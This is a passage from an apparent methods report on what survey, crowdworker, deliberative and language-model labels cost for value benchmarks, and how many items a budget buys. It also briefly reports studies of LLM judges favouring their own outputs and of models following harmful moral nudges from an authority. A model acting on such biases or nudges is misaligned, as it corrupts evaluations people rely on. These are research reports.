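The General Social Survey is at the other extreme. It has tracked American attitudes since 1972 and relied on home interviews for most of that time. The National Science Foundation's award record, *GSS*, shows a grant of $7,998,747 for September 2025 to August 2027. HigherGov, a database of public contracts and grants, lists a target of 4,000 completed interviews per round. If the grant covers one round, each interview costs about $2,000. That fits the foundation's earlier plans to spend $14 million to $16 million on two rounds.

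The previous grant gives a slightly higher figure. HigherGov lists it at $16,889,313 for the 2022 and 2024 rounds, and the 2022 round produced 3,544 interviews. If both rounds were alike, an interview cost about $2,400 ($2,600). The government paid that grant in instalments, so dividing the first announced amount, $5.1 million, by the number of interviews would give less than a third of the true cost. Both grants also pay for publishing the data and for outreach, so interviewing alone costs less.

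These interviews are no longer all face to face. In 2022 the survey's organisers randomly assigned households to get either a visit first and a web questionnaire later, or the reverse. *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) reports that an interview cost about 50% more when the visit came first. Both sequences reached response rates of about 50%. The two groups' answers differed noticeably after the first stage, but once people had been offered the second option, fewer than 4% of the differences were statistically significant, which is what chance alone would produce. A benchmark builder would therefore gain very little by starting with visits.

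One thousand interviews at $2,000 each would cost $2 million. If each interview covered 100 items, a label would cost $20,000 and a single judgment $20, more than 20 times NORC's price. NORC's price is lower partly because an omnibus client doesn't pay to build the panel. *Survey Costs* (Olson, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes infrastructure costs, which support all of an organisation's surveys, from the fixed and variable costs of one survey. NORC has already recruited its panel by post, by telephone and in person, and can spread that expense over many clients.

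Survey organisations differ in which costs they count as fixed. Olson and colleagues describe Kronschnabl's analysis of contracts for a European survey in 28 countries, in which the contractors disagreed widely on this. Some organisations don't let staff record more than 40 hours a week, however long they work, so even careful accounts can understate costs. A published price is more useful for planning a benchmark than the cost per interview from another project, because a firm will accept the published price.

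### Splitting the questionnaire

A builder with more items than one person can answer can give each respondent a random part of the list. This is a *split questionnaire*. The table applies it to the Cooperative Election Study's price, assuming one-minute scenarios and no extra charge for the split:

| Versions of the questionnaire | Items in total | Respondents per item | Cost per label | Margin of error |
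|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | $1,440 | 3 points |
| 2 | 20 | 500 | $720 | 4 points |
| 5 | 50 | 200 | $290 | 7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | $140 | 10 points |

Going from one version to ten makes the benchmark ten times as long for the same money, while the margin of error on each label grows only about threefold. This is usually a good trade if the builder wants an average score over many items, because random errors in separate labels partly cancel out, but a bad one if each label has to be reliable on its own.

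When a builder splits a survey into versions, estimates for subgroups become imprecise first. Suppose a fifth of the respondents are over 65, and the builder wants to know what they think of an assistant that informs on an elderly man. Without a split, 200 of them answer the medicine item and the margin of error is 7 points. With five versions, only 40 do, and the margin is 15 points. Unless some respondents see both the medicine item and an item about hospital records, the builder also can't tell whether the same people favour privacy in both cases.

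Some polling firms recruit more people so that they can split up the questions without losing precision. In March 2026, Verasight (2026) randomly assigned 5,000 American adults to five sets of questions, so that 1,000 people answered each set. Verasight's *MPSA Omnibus* (2026) spread 131 questions over three groups of 1,000 in the same way. Each respondent gets a shorter questionnaire, which should reduce fatigue, but every item still requires paying for 1,000 judgments.

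Splitting the sample helps less with an ordinary omnibus survey, where the firm charges per question. Unless the firm offers a discount for asking only part of the sample, the builder would pay full price for fewer answers.

### When a survey costs more than a discussion

A survey label costs the number of respondents times the price of a judgment. It becomes dearer than a discussion once that product passes the price of the verdict. The next table gives the number of respondents at which this happens, using the central prices for verdicts from the earlier formats, NORC's and YouGov's prices for ten items, and one-minute judgments on Prolific:

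| Discussion | Price | NORC | YouGov omnibus | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small group of crowdworkers | $74 | 80 | 140 | 240 |
| Five such groups on the same item | $275 | 300 | 520 | 880 |
| One online group with automated moderation | $440 | 480 | 830 | 1,400 |
| One citizens' jury | $12,000 | 13,000 | 22,600 | 38,000 |

The usual survey of 1,000 people therefore costs more than a verdict from a small group of crowdworkers, whether the builder uses NORC, YouGov or Prolific. With NORC or YouGov, it also costs more than a verdict from an online group of ten. With any of the three, it costs far less than a jury. The NORC and YouGov prices include programming and fieldwork, but the Prolific price would rise if it counted the time the builder's own staff spend on that work.

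The comparison depends on the number of respondents. A split questionnaire with 200 people per item costs $290 at the Cooperative Election Study's price, almost the same as five groups of crowdworkers. For that money the builder can have 200 quick opinions with a margin of error of 7 points, or the considered answers of about 11 people whose groups finished. Eleven people would give a margin of 30 points even if they were a random sample and hadn't influenced one another. The survey is therefore the better purchase for finding out how opinion divides in a country, but adding respondents to it won't show what they would think after hearing an objection.

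### Estimates for both methods

The crowdworker estimates below assume 200, 100 and 50 items in the low, central and high cases, the same as the estimates for groups of crowdworkers. Staff time costs $50 an hour, and the staff hours are invented: 40 in the central case and 100 in the high case. In the low case, an academic pays Connect's minimum for a quick task. In the high case, a company pays 20 workers per item to read a briefing before they answer, then discards half of their judgments, leaving ten per item.

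| Crowdworkers answering alone | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable judgments per item | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Time per judgment | 20 seconds | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Hourly pay | $7.50 | $12 | $15 |
| Platform fee | 25% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Judgments kept | 95% | 85% | 50% |
| Pay and fees per label, including discards | $0.16 | $1.57 | $35.70 |
| Briefing | – | – | $75 |
| Staff time per label | donated | $20 | $100 |
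| **Cost per label** | **$0.16** | **$22** | **$210** |

For surveys, the low estimate assumes the builder runs a split questionnaire on Prolific with 20-second items and donated staff time. The central estimate assumes the builder buys 100 items from NORC, ten at a time, which would take about 20 weeks at one survey every two weeks. The high estimate uses the General Social Survey's cost for 1,000 interviews of 100 items each. That may be too low for a new survey, which would spread its fixed costs over a quarter as many people.

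| Survey respondents | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable judgments per item | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Price per judgment | $0.10 | $0.93 | $20 |
| Staff time per label | donated | $20 | included |
| **Cost per label** | **$21** | **$945** | **$20,000** |
| Margin of error before weighting | 7 points | 3 points | 3 points |

Staff time makes up more than 90% of the central price of a crowdworker label and about 2% of the central price of a survey label. If the same 40 staff hours could cover 1,000 items instead of 100, the price of a crowdworker label would fall from $22 to less than $4, while a survey label would still cost more than $900.

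## Pricing labels generated by language models

Only $1.57 of the $22 cost of a crowdworker label goes to the workers and the platform. A builder who has a language model answer the medicine item instead saves at most $1.57, or $157 over 100 items, unless the model also saves staff time. The saving matters far more for a collection the size of the Commonsense Norm Bank, whose 1.7 million judgments would cost about $530,000 from crowdworkers.

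### The token arithmetic

Companies charge for language models by the *token*, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They charge less for input tokens, which the model reads, than for output tokens, which it writes and which include any reasoning before the answer.

> **model fees per label** = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × number of answers

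The number of answers is how many times the builder asks one model, or how many models she asks.

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used about 8.1 million input tokens and 2.1 million output tokens to label 25,974 comments, or roughly 310 in and 80 out per comment. The input was the instructions and the comment, and the output was two yes-or-no answers with a sentence of explanation for each. The medicine item would need about the same, so the prices below assume 300 tokens in and 80 out. For long reasoning, the prices include another 2,000 output tokens, which is an **invented** figure.

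Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the price of a leading model, and Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* that of a cheap one:

| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | One short answer | One answer with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.0056 | $0.086 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.00007 | $0.0011 |

OpenAI's prices are the same at both ends of the range. Its *Compare models* lists $8 and $40 for its most capable model, and GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50. Developers who can wait for answers often pay half.

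At these prices, 1.7 million short answers would cost about $120 from Haiku or $9,500 from Fable. Long reasoning would raise Fable's cost to about $146,000. Some models don't let the builder switch reasoning off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, lists five levels of reasoning effort, the lowest of which is "low".

More reasoning doesn't necessarily make labels much better. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* also tested Qwen3.5, a model anyone can download, with and without reasoning. Renting the hardware would have cost about $73 with reasoning and $7 without. The labels matched the human majority 80.3% of the time with reasoning and 78.9% without, and classifiers trained on the two sets of labels performed about equally well.

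Prices also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* listed that model at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, ten times what Haiku 5.5 costs.

### Hostile comments for a tenth of a cent

The April 2026 version of *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* compares GPT-5.2 and human labels for whether TikTok comments under videos by German political parties were hostile to immigrants. It reports that 25,974 GPT-5.2 labels cost $43, or about $0.002 each, while 3,800 human annotations cost $316, or $0.083 each. Classifiers, small models that sort comments automatically, did about equally well overall when trained on either set. But those trained on GPT-5.2's labels flagged too many comments as hostile, especially where hostility was hard to tell from criticism of immigration policy.

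The revised version, published in October, is more favourable to the model. The labels cost $28, plus about $6 for filtering out irrelevant comments. When the prompt asked both whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively, classifiers trained on all the GPT-5.2 labels beat the human-trained ones in three of four comparisons. Their ratio of false alarms to misses was also almost the same as that of the human-trained classifiers. But they made 11–30% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2–14% for the human-trained classifiers.

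The price given for human labels is somewhat inflated. The study divides the $416 total by 5,000 comments to get $0.083 each, but some comments were judged more than once. The 3,800 training comments got one judgment each, and the 1,200 test comments got three to six. Dividing by all 8,150 judgments gives $0.05 per judgment. GPT-5.2 still cost about a fiftieth of that.

Cheap labels can work for training without being accurate enough for a benchmark. A classifier can learn a sensible rule from thousands of labels even if some are wrong, but each wrong label in a benchmark lowers the score of a model that answered correctly. The researchers tested every classifier against human labels and concluded that people remain essential for evaluation.

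### Asking several models

A panel of five leading models costs five times as much as one, and two recent papers test cheaper ways to get the benefit of several models. *Cost-aware LLM-based Online Dataset Annotation* (Elumar, Tekin and Yagan, 2025) describes software that chooses which models to ask about each item, weighing their likely accuracy against their price. On a knowledge test and a set of film reviews, it matched or beat a vote among all the models at much lower cost. *Aggregating Crowd of LLMs for Cost-Effective Data Annotation* (Liu and Hou, 2026) reports on pooling the answers of small open models on 12,277 passages from scholarly articles. The pooled answers were better than those of any single small model, and adding human labels improved them further.

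A simple version for the medicine item would query a cheap model three times, with long reasoning, and use Fable only when the answers differ. If they differ on a fifth of items, the average cost is 3 × $0.0011 + 0.2 × $0.086, or about $0.02 per item instead of $0.086. Over 1,000 items this saves about $65, the cost of little more than an hour of staff time at $50 an hour, so spending a week building the system would not be worthwhile for an ordinary benchmark. For 1.7 million items it would save about $110,000.

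Both papers tested tasks with checkable answers. On value items, agreement among models is poor evidence that an item is easy. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that pairs of leading models gave the same moral label 91% of the time, compared with 88% for pairs of people. The panel may therefore vote unanimously on an item that people disagree about, and the software would never send that item for further review.

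### Prompts, checks and withdrawn models

The full cost is higher than the token price, a warning also given in the pronoun study. Ten hours of writing and testing prompts cost $500, which would buy about 89,000 short answers from Fable. The work can be worth it, as in the TikTok study, where switching from one general question to two narrower ones raised GPT-5.2's agreement with the human majority from 77% to 84%. But measuring that gain required human labels. If the human budget is divided evenly across judgments, the 1,200 test comments account for about $220 of it, eight times what GPT-5.2 cost.

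The best record of what checking costs comes from an older project, *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 generated 218,000 statements of the values, rights and duties that bear on 31,000 everyday situations, such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, at a cost of $1,043.80 ($1,140 in 2026 prices). Having three crowdworkers check the statements for about 3,000 of those situations, a tenth of the data, cost $4,680 ($5,100), more than four times the cost of generating the full set. The checking cost **$1.56 ($1.70) per situation**.

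The three workers unanimously approved 91% of the statements. Individual workers approved 97%, and three people who each approved 97% at random would also all approve the same statement 91% of the time. The workers hardly ever agreed on which statements were bad, so the check would probably have missed many errors. They also judged only whether a value was relevant to a situation, not whether the action was right. Asking workers to answer the item before they see the model's label gives a more informative check.

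Sorensen and colleagues' second check was closer to a value judgment. They asked 613 people, recruited for their diversity, whether they agreed with the statements for 100 situations. This cost about $3,560 ($3,880), or $36 ($39) per situation, and gave each statement about 45 responses. Agreement averaged more than 80% but fell as low as 8%, a spread the cheaper check could not have shown.

Checking a model's labels against workers' answers saves money only if the workers answer a sample of the items. If they answer every item, the builder has a full set of human labels and no longer needs the model's. Suppose she expects the model to match people on 90% of items and wants to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points. She needs to check at most about 140 items, however large the benchmark. For a benchmark of 100 items, she needs to check nearly 60, so the model replaces fewer than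 half of the human labels.

Labelling costs more if the provider later withdraws the model. Anthropic marks Claude Opus 3 and an early Claude Sonnet 3.5 as deprecated, and customers temporarily lost access to Claude Fable 5. OpenAI keeps customised models running only until it deprecates their base models. The builder keeps any existing labels but can no longer get labels for new items from the same model. Relabelling 1,000 items with five reasoned answers each would cost about $430 in fees, and checking 140 of them again would cost another $240, excluding staff time. A downloadable model avoids the problem because the builder can keep a copy.

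A different model may also produce some of the labels even when the chosen model has not been withdrawn. Anthropic's safeguards automatically route many questions about biology and cybersecurity from Fable to less capable models, so a benchmark with items on those subjects should record which model answered each item.

### Where model labels match people's

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of model labels on contested items. The researchers collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, along with 51,776 judgments from commenters. They asked each model about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgments of it, 32 on average, and compared the share of "acceptable" answers from the model with the share from commenters.

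The best single models missed the human share by an average of 25 percentage points. A panel that drew its answers from several models did slightly better, at 22 points. With about 32 commenters per dilemma, chance alone would produce a gap of around 7 points on an evenly divided dilemma, so it doesn't explain most of the difference.

The models did well when at least nine in ten commenters agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, their gap from the commenters grew to about 30 points for the panel and 34 for the GPT models. On many of these, the GPT models gave the same answer nearly every time, usually "acceptable". Labeling each of these dilemmas 50–50, without collecting any answers, would have been more accurate. Buying more answers doesn't fix this, because repeated answers measure how much one model varies rather than how much people disagree.

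Russo and colleagues narrowed the gap by prompting models with values that people commonly cite on each topic. This improved the match by 64%, but it required collecting human explanations first. Giving the models an age and gender to imitate didn't help.

These models were from 2024 and early 2025, and the people were Reddit commenters, who aren't a representative sample of any country. Newer results on majority answers are similar. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* found that most models' labels closely followed the human majority, although one small model matched it only about half the time on questions about which outcome is better. Models and people also gave different reasons for the same answer. On the distribution of answers, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes work on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare.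 Larger models shared people's average preferences but exaggerated them, applying them almost deterministically. Their answers also depended on the language of the prompt.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* reports the most encouraging result. It used four *base models*, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. An algorithm searched, without using human labels, for a set of labels that were consistent and predicted one another well. On a sample from the Commonsense Norm Bank, the labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, and training a model on them worked about as well as training it on human labels.

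The method was weakest at comparing how good two outcomes were. Two of the smaller models reached only 60% accuracy on this task, compared with 50% for guessing. The other test set, ETHICS, leaves out ambiguous scenarios and often required four of five human labellers to agree, so the medicine item would probably have been excluded. The result therefore fits Russo and colleagues' finding that models can supply labels for items that most people would answer alike, which are also the items where five crowdworkers are enough.

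### Marking models against a model

Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 labels 100 items and differs from the human majority on 12 of them. If models are scored against Fable's labels, one that matches the human majority on every item scores 88%, while a close relative of Fable that makes the same 12 mistakes scores 100%. The second model ranks higher because it resembles the labeller, and readers can't detect the error from the scores alone.

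A related problem when models grade free-text answers is *self-preference*, a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls it a direct threat to the validity of such grading. Researchers disagree about how much of it is bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model compared with a much weaker one may correctly prefer its own answers every time. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises the same difficulty for models that also handle images.

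Researchers can separate the two explanations in mathematics by checking who was right. They can't do this for the medicine item, so they can't easily show that a value benchmark's labeller is impartial. Fixing the labels in advance at least prevents a model from recognising its own writing, but models that share the labeller's opinions still score higher.

A builder can reduce the problem by taking labels from companies whose models she isn't testing, but the high agreement among leading models suggests that some of it will remain. Human labels on a sample of items are a better safeguard, because she can check whether the ranking of models changes when she scores them on those items alone.

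### Simulated deliberation

Models can also argue with one another. Suppose five leading models each write a 300-token argument about the medicine item, then a reply after reading all five arguments, then a final answer after reading the whole exchange. This takes 15 requests, with a total of 27,000 input tokens and 3,400 output tokens. The input grows each round because the transcript gets longer.

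| | Without long reasoning | With 2,000 tokens of reasoning per request |
|---|---|---|
| Five models at $8 / $40 | $0.35 | $1.55 |
| Five models at $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.004 | $0.02 |

Even the most expensive model-generated version costs about a fiftieth of the $74 for a verdict from three crowdworkers. But it isn't a deliberated verdict, because the discussion included no people, and so no one whose father has stopped taking his pills or who has to live with an assistant that reports on him.

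Models in a simulated discussion might also change their answers for bad reasons. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested how models respond to nudges, such as an appeal to moral authority. On factual questions they followed good nudges more readily than bad ones, but on moral questions they followed both about equally. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, followed harmful nudges from a moral authority 32% of the time when it reasoned in one or two sentences, and 56% when it could reason at length. If newer models behave similarly, a confident opening message could decide a simulated discussion, and paying for more reasoning could make that more likely. The panel in Russo and colleagues' study avoided this risk because its models answered separately.

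Simulated deliberation is more useful before people meet. For a dollar or two, a builder can use it to check whether the medicine item's wording is ambiguous, collect objections for the briefing, and see which missing details come up repeatedly in the models' responses. Each briefing page in the crowdworker budget cost $75, so even a modest saving in drafting time would pay for the simulation many times over.

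A builder who wants to use the simulation to forecast human verdicts should first test it on a deliberation that people have already held. The Finnish Citizens' Parliament, for example, made its participants more favourable to legalising cannabis. Simulated groups given the same briefing should show a similar shift. The test should preferably use a topic whose result can't be in the models' training data.

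### Prices with and without human checking

The estimates use the same 200, 100 and 50 items as the crowdworker estimates. Staff time again costs $50 an hour, and the staff hours are invented. In the low case, Haiku gives one short answer per item, and three crowdworkers check a tenth of the labels at the lowest price from the previous section. In the central case, leading models give five reasoned answers per item, and workers check every label at Value Kaleidoscope's price. In the high case, models simulate five discussions per item with a page of briefing, and all the discussions are rerun after a model is withdrawn. A diverse group of about 45 people is also asked whether they agree with each label.

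| Per label | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fees | $0.00007 | $0.43 | $16 |
| Briefing | – | – | $75 |
| Staff time (donated, 20 or 80 hours in total) | – | $10 | $80 |
| **Cost without human checking** | **$0.00007** | **$10** | **$170** |
| Payments for checking | $0.016 | $1.70 | $39 |
| Staff time for checking (donated, 10 or 20 hours) | – | $5 | $20 |
| **Cost with human checking** | **$0.02** | **$17** | **$230** |

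In the central case, a checked model label costs $17 and a crowdworker label costs $22. The whole difference comes from assuming 30 staff hours for the model labels instead of 40. The saving is more dependable when there are more items to label. For 1,000 items and the same staff hours, with 140 labels checked, a model label costs about $2.20, compared with $3.60 for a label from five crowdworkers.

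## Working out the benchmark size a budget buys

The number of items a benchmark needs depends on what its builder wants to learn. Spotting a model that disagrees with people on half of all questions takes far fewer items than showing that one leading model agrees with them slightly more often than another. To find out how opinion divides on the medicine item, the builder needs more answers to that item rather than more items.

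### Measuring one model's score

The simplest score is the share of items on which a model's answer matches the label. Each item counts as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the model matches on a share *p* of items, the variance of a single item's result is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent items divides the variance by *n*. The **standard error**, the typical size of the chance error in the score, is the square root:

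> **standard error** = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

As with surveys, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times this, but *n* now counts items instead of people. Solving for *n* gives the number of items needed:

| True score | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 2,401 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 | 1,537 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 865 |

A cautious planner uses the top row, because nobody knows the score in advance.

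The formula treats the items as a random draw from all the similar items the builder could have written. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, calls performance on that wider set "generalized accuracy" and performance on the benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy". Almost everyone cares about the wider set, because people will ask an AI assistant about other families and other medicines. The sampling error wouldn't apply for someone who cared only about the benchmark's 97 questions.

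The standard error formula can be badly wrong when there are few items. If a jury supplies nine labels and a model matches all of them, the standard error is zero, as if the score were certain. A Bayesian calculation that starts with every score equally likely puts the true score between 69% and nearly 100%. Most benchmarks with deliberated labels will have fewer than a few hundred items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars are generally too narrow at that size, and recommends Bayesian and other alternatives.

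### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose model A matches 80% of labels and model B matches 75%. If they answer different items, A may have had the easier set, and the variances add up to 0.16 + 0.1875 = 0.3475 per item. If they answer the same items, the comparison depends only on items where exactly one model matches the label. If A alone matches on 10% of items and B alone on 5%, the variance of the difference is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475 per item.

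For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of items is about 7.85 times that variance, divided by the square of the difference. The builder needs about 460 shared items, or about 1,090 separate items for each model, which means paying for 2,180 labels. A builder comparing more than two models can use repeated-measures analysis of variance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that this analysis is equivalent to the paired test when there are only two models.

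Detecting smaller differences takes many more items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions under plausible assumptions, and advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

Asking each model the same question several times can reduce the number of labels needed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. For two models that each get half the questions right, the smallest statistically significant difference is 11 percentage points if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions, 8 if it compares their answers question by question, and between 2 and 4 if it also averages repeated answers.

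Taking more answers per question can save money when labels are expensive. In one of Miller's hypothetical examples, taking ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest detectable difference on 198 questions from 13.2 points to 7.5. Achieving the same by adding questions would take about 410 more. At $275 each, the price of a label from five small groups of crowdworkers, labeling them would cost about $113,000. The additional answers from two leading models, with long reasoning, would cost about $300.

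The saving disappears if a model nearly always gives the same answer when a question is repeated. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 coding problems. On about 80% of problems, a model passed either all five times or never. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the error bar by at most 14%. Value items may be similar, since the GPT models that Russo and colleagues tested gave the same answer nearly every time on many divided dilemmas. Asking each question two or three times in a pilot would show whether more repetition is worthwhile.

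### How many verdicts each item needs

The builder can also spend more on each item by having several groups decide it. Suppose the score is the model's average agreement with those groups' verdicts. Two kinds of variance affect it. The *between-item variance*, σb², arises because the model agrees with people more often on some items than on others. The *within-item variance*, σw², arises because different groups may reach different verdicts on the same item. With *k* verdicts on each of *n* items:

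> **variance of the score** = (σb² + σw²/*k*)/*n*

More items reduce both parts, but more verdicts per item reduce only the second. Now let each item cost c0 to write and brief, and each usable verdict cost c1. A budget *B* buys *n* = *B*/(c0 + *k*c1) items. Substituting this into the variance and multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on *k*: σb²c1*k*, which grows with it, and σw²c0/*k*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so:

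> **best number of verdicts per item**, *k* = √(c0σw² / (c1σb²))

Zhou and colleagues derive the same formula for repeated runs of a model on coding problems. The more an item costs relative to a verdict, the better it is to collect more verdicts on each of fewer items.

Nobody can know the two variances before a pilot. In another of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, which makes σw² twice σb². The table uses that ratio throughout, although single workers probably vary more than groups do:

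| What the builder buys | c0 | c1 | Best *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crowdworker's judgment | $20 | $0.31 | 11 |
| A verdict from three crowdworkers | $175 | $27 | 3.6 |
| A verdict from an online group of ten | $300 | $420 | 1.2 |
| A citizens' jury's verdict | $300 | $11,700 | 0.2 |

The costs come from the central estimates. c0 is staff time for single crowdworkers, staff time plus the briefing for groups of three, and the briefing alone for online groups. The $440 price of an online verdict is based on every room discussing the same 16 items, so that at least about 13 usable verdicts could share one briefing. If each room has its own items, each verdict needs its own $300 briefing, and an item with one verdict costs $720.

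For crowdworkers working alone, the formula supports asking 11 people instead of the usual three to five, and going from five to 11 adds less than $2 to a $22 label. For groups of three crowdworkers, the earlier assumption of five groups per item is about right, because it yields 3.7 usable verdicts. A single verdict per item would allow more items for the same money but widen the error bar by about 20%.

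The best number of juries is below one, and the fewest anyone can buy is one. This result doesn't depend much on the $300 figure. If $5,000 of the $12,000 paid for preparation that a second jury could reuse, the best number would still be 1.2.

The best number of ratings per item also depends on how the benchmark uses the answers. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used data on how people rated comments, chatbot conversations and tweets to simulate two models, one that answered as people did and one that did so with added noise. It then found the fewest human ratings needed to tell the two apart reliably. When the score compared majority answers, one or two ratings per item worked best on four of the five datasets. When it compared the full distribution of answers, the best number per item ranged from 40 to 240, and the total needed was the same or lower.

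*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that three to five raters per item are often too few and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. At $0.31 each, 1,000 ratings would cost $310. But the simulated models differed a good deal, and telling apart two models that perform similarly would take more ratings. The simulation also ignored the cost of writing items. Including that cost makes it more attractive to add ratings to existing items.

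### What one verdict per item cannot show

If each item has only one verdict, the builder can still calculate an error bar for the score, but cannot tell how much of the disagreement comes from the model and how much from chance differences between groups. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a single observation gives little information about the underlying variation.

With one verdict per item, nobody can tell how close a model's score is to the best possible score. Suppose a model matches 80% of online verdicts on yes-or-no items. If any two groups would nearly always agree, the model is wrong on a fifth of the items. If two groups would agree only 80% of the time, and all items were equally contested, even a model that always chose the more common verdict would match only about 89%, so a score of 80% would be much closer to the best possible.

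Running a second online group for every item would cut the number of items the budget buys from 140 to about 88, but it would widen the error bar by only 3% because each item's score becomes more reliable. Zhou and colleagues found a similarly flat curve around the best number of runs. For a jury, repeating every item would widen the error bar by about 15%, which is harder to justify when the benchmark is already tiny.

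The builder can also repeat only some of the items. Giving 50 online items to a second group costs about $21,000 and shows how often groups agree, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points if the true rate is near 80%. Those items should be a random sample, because choosing the most controversial ones would make the groups look less consistent than they are.

### When one group decides many items

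So far the calculations have treated items as independent, but one group usually decides several. If an online group includes a persuasive advocate of privacy, it may vote against telling the daughter in the medicine item, letting an employer read staff messages, and letting a school track its pupils. A model whose answers favor safety would then lose points on all three items because of one person.

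Let *m* be the number of items a group decides and ρ the correlation between a model's results on two items decided by the same group. The clustering penalty multiplies the variance of the score:

> **clustering penalty** = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Suppose 20 online rooms each decide 13 usable items, for a total of 260, and ρ is 0.1, an **invented value**. The penalty is 1 + 12 × 0.1 = 2.2, so the 260 items give as much information as about 118 independent ones. Reshuffling participants into new rooms after each session reduces the number of usable items per group to about three. This lowers the penalty to 1.2, and the same items then give as much information as about 217 independent ones. Reshuffling seems worthwhile because software can do it at almost no cost. Some correlation will remain because participants keep their opinions when they change rooms.

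A correlation of 0.1 may be optimistic. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) studied social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20. When the analysis ignored that the same people had rated a whole batch, 500 ratings were enough to find a significant difference in accuracy between two simulated models. Accounting for the batches raised this to 2,500. If the penalty formula explained the whole increase, the correlation ρ would be about 0.2. The researchers tried only a few budget sizes, so this figure is rough.

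Ten versions of the medicine item, with different drugs and relatives, could share most of a briefing, but they might be too alike to add much information. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on school maths problems generated from templates. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points on ten problems from each of ten templates. The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74, which means ten of them give about as much information as 1.3 independent problems. For coding tasks from the same software project, the correlation was typically only about 0.03, so a builder has to measure it for her own items.

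A small benchmark with only one jury can't supply that measurement, because there is no second jury to compare. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from separate pilot data. When the calculation reflected how the problems were chosen, it predicted the loss of precision to within a few percent in most tests. Earlier online deliberations on similar subjects could serve as a pilot if their organisers recorded who was in each room.

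Model-generated labels are the extreme case, because one model may label everything. However many items it labels, its labels are worth no more than 1/ρ independent ones. If ρ were only 0.01, a million of them would be worth at most 100 independent labels. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a related problem with models that grade answers on a safety benchmark. The choice of grading model accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and adding items didn't reduce it. Using three graders and three prompts rather than one of each cut the standard error by about half. A builder with money left over should therefore pay for labels from more models before adding another 10,000 items.

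### What three budgets buy

The next table shows each budget divided by the price of a finished item. A jury or online group gives one verdict per item. With small groups of crowdworkers, five groups judge each item and produce 3.7 usable verdicts on average. Survey labels use 1,000 respondents in the central case, and model-generated labels include human checking. The main figure is the number of items at the central price, and the brackets give the number at the high price followed by the number at the low price.

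| Method | Price per item: low, central, high | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | $1,500, $12,000, $270,000 | 0 | 8 (0–67) | 83 (3–670) |
| Online group of ten | $163, $720, $3,340 | 0 | 140 (30–610) | 1,400 (300–6,100) |
| Small groups of crowdworkers | $20, $275, $960 | 36 (10–500) | 360 (100–5,000) | 3,600 (1,000–50,000) |
| Survey | $21, $945, $20,000 | 10 (0–480) | 110 (5–4,800) | 1,100 (50–48,000) |
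| Crowdworkers answering alone | $0.16, $22, $210 | 450 (48–62,000) | 4,500 (480–620,000) | 45,000 (4,800–6.2 million) |
| Language model, checked | $0.02, $17, $230 | 590 (43–500,000) | 5,900 (430–5 million) | 59,000 (4,300–50 million) |

The zeros mean that the budget doesn't cover the minimum purchase. The cheapest jury event costs $67,750, and an online event costs $10,400 for the lottery alone, before any deliberation. The central jury event costs $106,000, so the builder with $100,000 would have to trim it slightly to get her eight labels.

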